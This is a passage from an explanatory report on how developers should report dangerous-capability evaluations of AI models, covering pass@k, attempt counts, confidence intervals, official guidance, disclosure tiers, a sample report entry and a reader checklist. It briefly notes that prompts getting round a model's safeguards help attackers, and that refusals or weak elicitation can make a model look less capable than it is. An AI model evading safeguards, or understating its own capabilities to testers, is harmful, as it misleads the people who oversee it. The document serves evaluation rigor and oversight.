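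*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, suggests a short summary that pairs each score with its measure and prompting method. In the example for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, Dhar and colleagues left the measure blank for 6 of 11 capability tests because they could not establish it. Like the other proposal, *EvalCards* has no column for the number of attempts or for uncertainty, so a developer could fill in every box and still leave a reader unable to compute an interval.

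### What official and professional guidance requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Internal validity means the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, and external validity means the result holds outside test conditions. A second team can't reproduce a pass@k score without knowing n and k, so a developer that withholds them could hardly meet the reproducibility requirement.

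The Network's own guidance, from July 2026, is more specific. It recommends that testers make several attempts per question and document how many they made and how they combined them, for example as pass@k, a majority answer or an average. It also recommends reporting a standard error or an interval and, where possible, using a power calculation to decide how many questions are needed. The Network sets no minimum number of attempts and leaves testers to weigh precision against their budget. It adds that a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because of how the provider's computers group requests, so testers can't assume that one attempt is enough at that setting.

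*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post written for the Network by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It takes the question-level view, defining the interval as the range of scores expected from a different set of similar questions. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, the post gives a range of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval.

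ISED adds that a second model with a score of 87 might not be better, because the two intervals overlap. That conclusion is right in this case, although overlap alone doesn't establish it, as METR's comparison of two software systems showed. If both models answered the same 100 questions once, the strongest possible evidence for the second model would be that it got four questions right that the first got wrong, and the first got none right that the second got wrong. Two equally good models would split four disagreements that unevenly, in one direction or the other, one time in eight.

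The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, calls the practices preliminary and voluntary. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. The Network's guidance builds on this draft, and NIST (2026) describes an earlier consensus among Network members as reflecting many of NIST's own efforts. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker support than agreement between two independent reviews would be.

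NIST has also published a report on the statistics themselves, which it announced in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It recommends generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest version, a question that the model solves with probability p has

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + difficulty effect of that question

and the analyst estimates the overall level and the spread of the difficulty effects together. NIST tried this on simulated data and on 22 models with three benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than methods without such a model. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, NIST separates two measures of accuracy that may differ and need different calculations, and the method's advantage depends on choosing the model correctly. The two measures appear to correspond to fixed questions and sampled questions.

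AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a standard for outside testers. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes five requirements: enough access to the model, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. Under the fourth, SecureBio promises to disclose which tests it ran, the agent software, tools and other settings, the model configurations, and how long SecureBio had access. The list doesn't explicitly include attempts or intervals, though a strict reader could count the number of attempts as one of the "other settings".

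### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. An example question about a dangerous pathogen could give a reader harmful knowledge, and a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards will work for an attacker as well as for a tester. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test unreliable for those models. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may also keep elicitation methods secret because the methods are commercially valuable.

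The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has tried to sort the details by risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* has three levels:

| Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | High-level methods, models tested, how the tester calculated the results, main findings, limitations such as low statistical power |
| Trusted experts, agencies and other developers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods, details of elicitation |
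| Only those responsible for safeguards | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private question sets |

Some entries can move to a more restricted level if the results are alarming. Many of the experts wanted elicitation details to be public, but the Forum found too little agreement for that. As a compromise, it suggests that developers might publish the hours spent on elicitation or the general kinds of tools used.

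Some experts also told the Frontier Model Forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a capability. This is sensible because such a claim depends heavily on elicitation, and if it is true, the details are less useful to an attacker. A general policy of keeping elicitation details secret therefore does the most damage to the claims that most need outside scrutiny.

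If a developer can't publish a detail, an independent party can check it. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit sensitive information without losing credit if it shows the information to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that party. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) also describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations and safety claims. Such a statement is useful only if it specifies what the third party saw. A reader told only that "outside experts reviewed our testing" can't tell whether the experts saw the prompts, the logs or just slides.

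The third party also has to be free to disagree with the developer. SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on its findings and doesn't let developers redact results because they are unfavourable. If it removes something itself, it says whether the removal affects the conclusion.

A more practical objection is that reporting adds work for developers, who write these reports under commercial deadlines. Reuel and colleagues observe that forms and checklists duplicate work and have had little uptake. They prefer to collect the information automatically, but that works only if someone has published it. McCaslin and colleagues reply that testers can satisfy many of their criteria in a few sentences. Running extra attempts or testing extra conditions costs money, but testers can report how many attempts they made with almost no extra work, because the number is already in the test's settings.

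The reasons for secrecy apply only weakly to the number of attempts. It contains no question, prompt or exploit, and OpenAI has published it for hacking tests without apparent harm. An attacker could use a success rate to estimate roughly how many tries to expect, but could already learn much of that from the published score. Secrecy matters more when a test targets one named, unrepaired system, but the tester can then withhold the name and still publish the number. A competitor might use the number to guess how much a developer spends on testing, but that seems a minor harm.

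Publishing results for individual questions is riskier. SecureBio publishes only overall statistics so that developers can't train their models on particular tasks. A report can avoid this problem by giving the number of questions that the model solved in none of its attempts, in one, in two and so on, without identifying the questions.

### A model entry

The entry below reports a hypothetical test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. It goes beyond STREAM by including a tally and stating what the tester resampled to get the interval.

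| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help judge whether the model could assist novices with laboratory work |
| Questions | 120 short-answer questions, two from each of 60 protocols; the full test |
| Model version | Helpful-only version of the release candidate, with no output filters |
| Setup | One prompt, chosen using 40 other questions; web search; temperature 1.0; up to 32,000 tokens per attempt |
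| Attempts | n = 5 per question, 600 in total; one answer per attempt; none discarded |
| Tally | No successes: 50 questions; one: 17; two: 13; three: 11; four: 11; five: 18 |
| Main score | pass@1 = 35.0% (210 of 600), because novices can't easily check an answer |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval 27–43%; one-sided 95% upper limit 41.5%; from 10,000 redraws of whole protocols with all their questions and attempts |
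| Repeated attempts | pass@5 = 58.3% (70 of 120), 95% interval 48–68% |
| Refusals | 12 attempts, counted as failures; score if counted as successes, 37.0% |
| Marking | Automatic; biologists rechecked 100 marks and found two wrong acceptances and two wrong rejections |
| Other conditions | Standard version of the model: 32.0%. Double the token limit: 36.0%, a change of +1.0 point (95% interval −3 to +5) |
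| Threshold | 50% on pass@1, fixed before testing; the upper limit must be below it to support a finding of absence |
| Conclusion | Below the threshold for novices in all three conditions |
| Withheld | The questions and exact prompt; a named government institute has read both, along with the logs, and confirms this entry |

A reader can check most of this from the tally. The successes add up to 210, and 70 questions have at least one. Treating all 120 questions as independent gives an interval of 28–42%, and the published one is slightly wider because the questions come in pairs. The unbiased estimator gives a pass@2 of 45.7%, which is missing from the entry. The tally also shows that even an unlimited number of attempts per question would narrow the interval by only about 8%, so running more would not be worthwhile.

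The conclusion is limited to novices because someone who could recognise the right answer among five would find it for 58% of the questions, which is above the threshold.

### Checks for a reader

The first checks cover the minimum a reader needs to interpret the score. Checks 7 to 9, on the setup, matter most when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability.

1. Find the measure, and k if it is pass@k. If the report says only that the model "solved" a question, one success in many attempts may have been enough, and the success rate on a single attempt could be far lower than the score.
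2. Find the number of questions and the number of attempts at each, and make sure that a "run" means one attempt per question. If only the attempts are missing and the score is pass@1, a Wilson interval based on the number of questions is roughly the widest that independent questions allow. Without the number of questions, no interval is possible.
3. Multiply the score by the total number of attempts. If no whole number of successes gives the published decimals, the tester may have dropped questions, given partial credit or misstated a count.
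4. Look for an interval and what the tester redrew to get it. If it was attempts, or if the report doesn't name the method, assume that the interval may be too narrow for a claim about other tasks.
5. Ask whether several questions share a source. If they do and the tester redrew them one by one, the interval is probably too narrow.
6. Be suspicious of a score of 0% or 100% with no margin. Even ten independent failures in a row leave room for a success rate of 26%.
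7. Check which version of the model ran and how the tester counted refusals. If the safeguards were on, a low score may reflect refusals that an attacker could get round.
8. Look for the prompts, tools and token limit. If they are missing, treat a low score as showing only what the model did in an unknown setup.
9. See whether the tester tried other conditions. If not, nobody knows how far the score might move, and a score just below a threshold is weak evidence of absence.
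10. For anything withheld, look for a named third party and a list of what it saw. If there is none, treat the detail as missing.
11. Compare the score with the threshold last. The developer should have fixed the threshold beforehand, for the same measure, and the whole interval or the relevant one-sided limit should be on the side claimed. If it isn't, the score doesn't establish the conclusion, and the developer needs other evidence for it.
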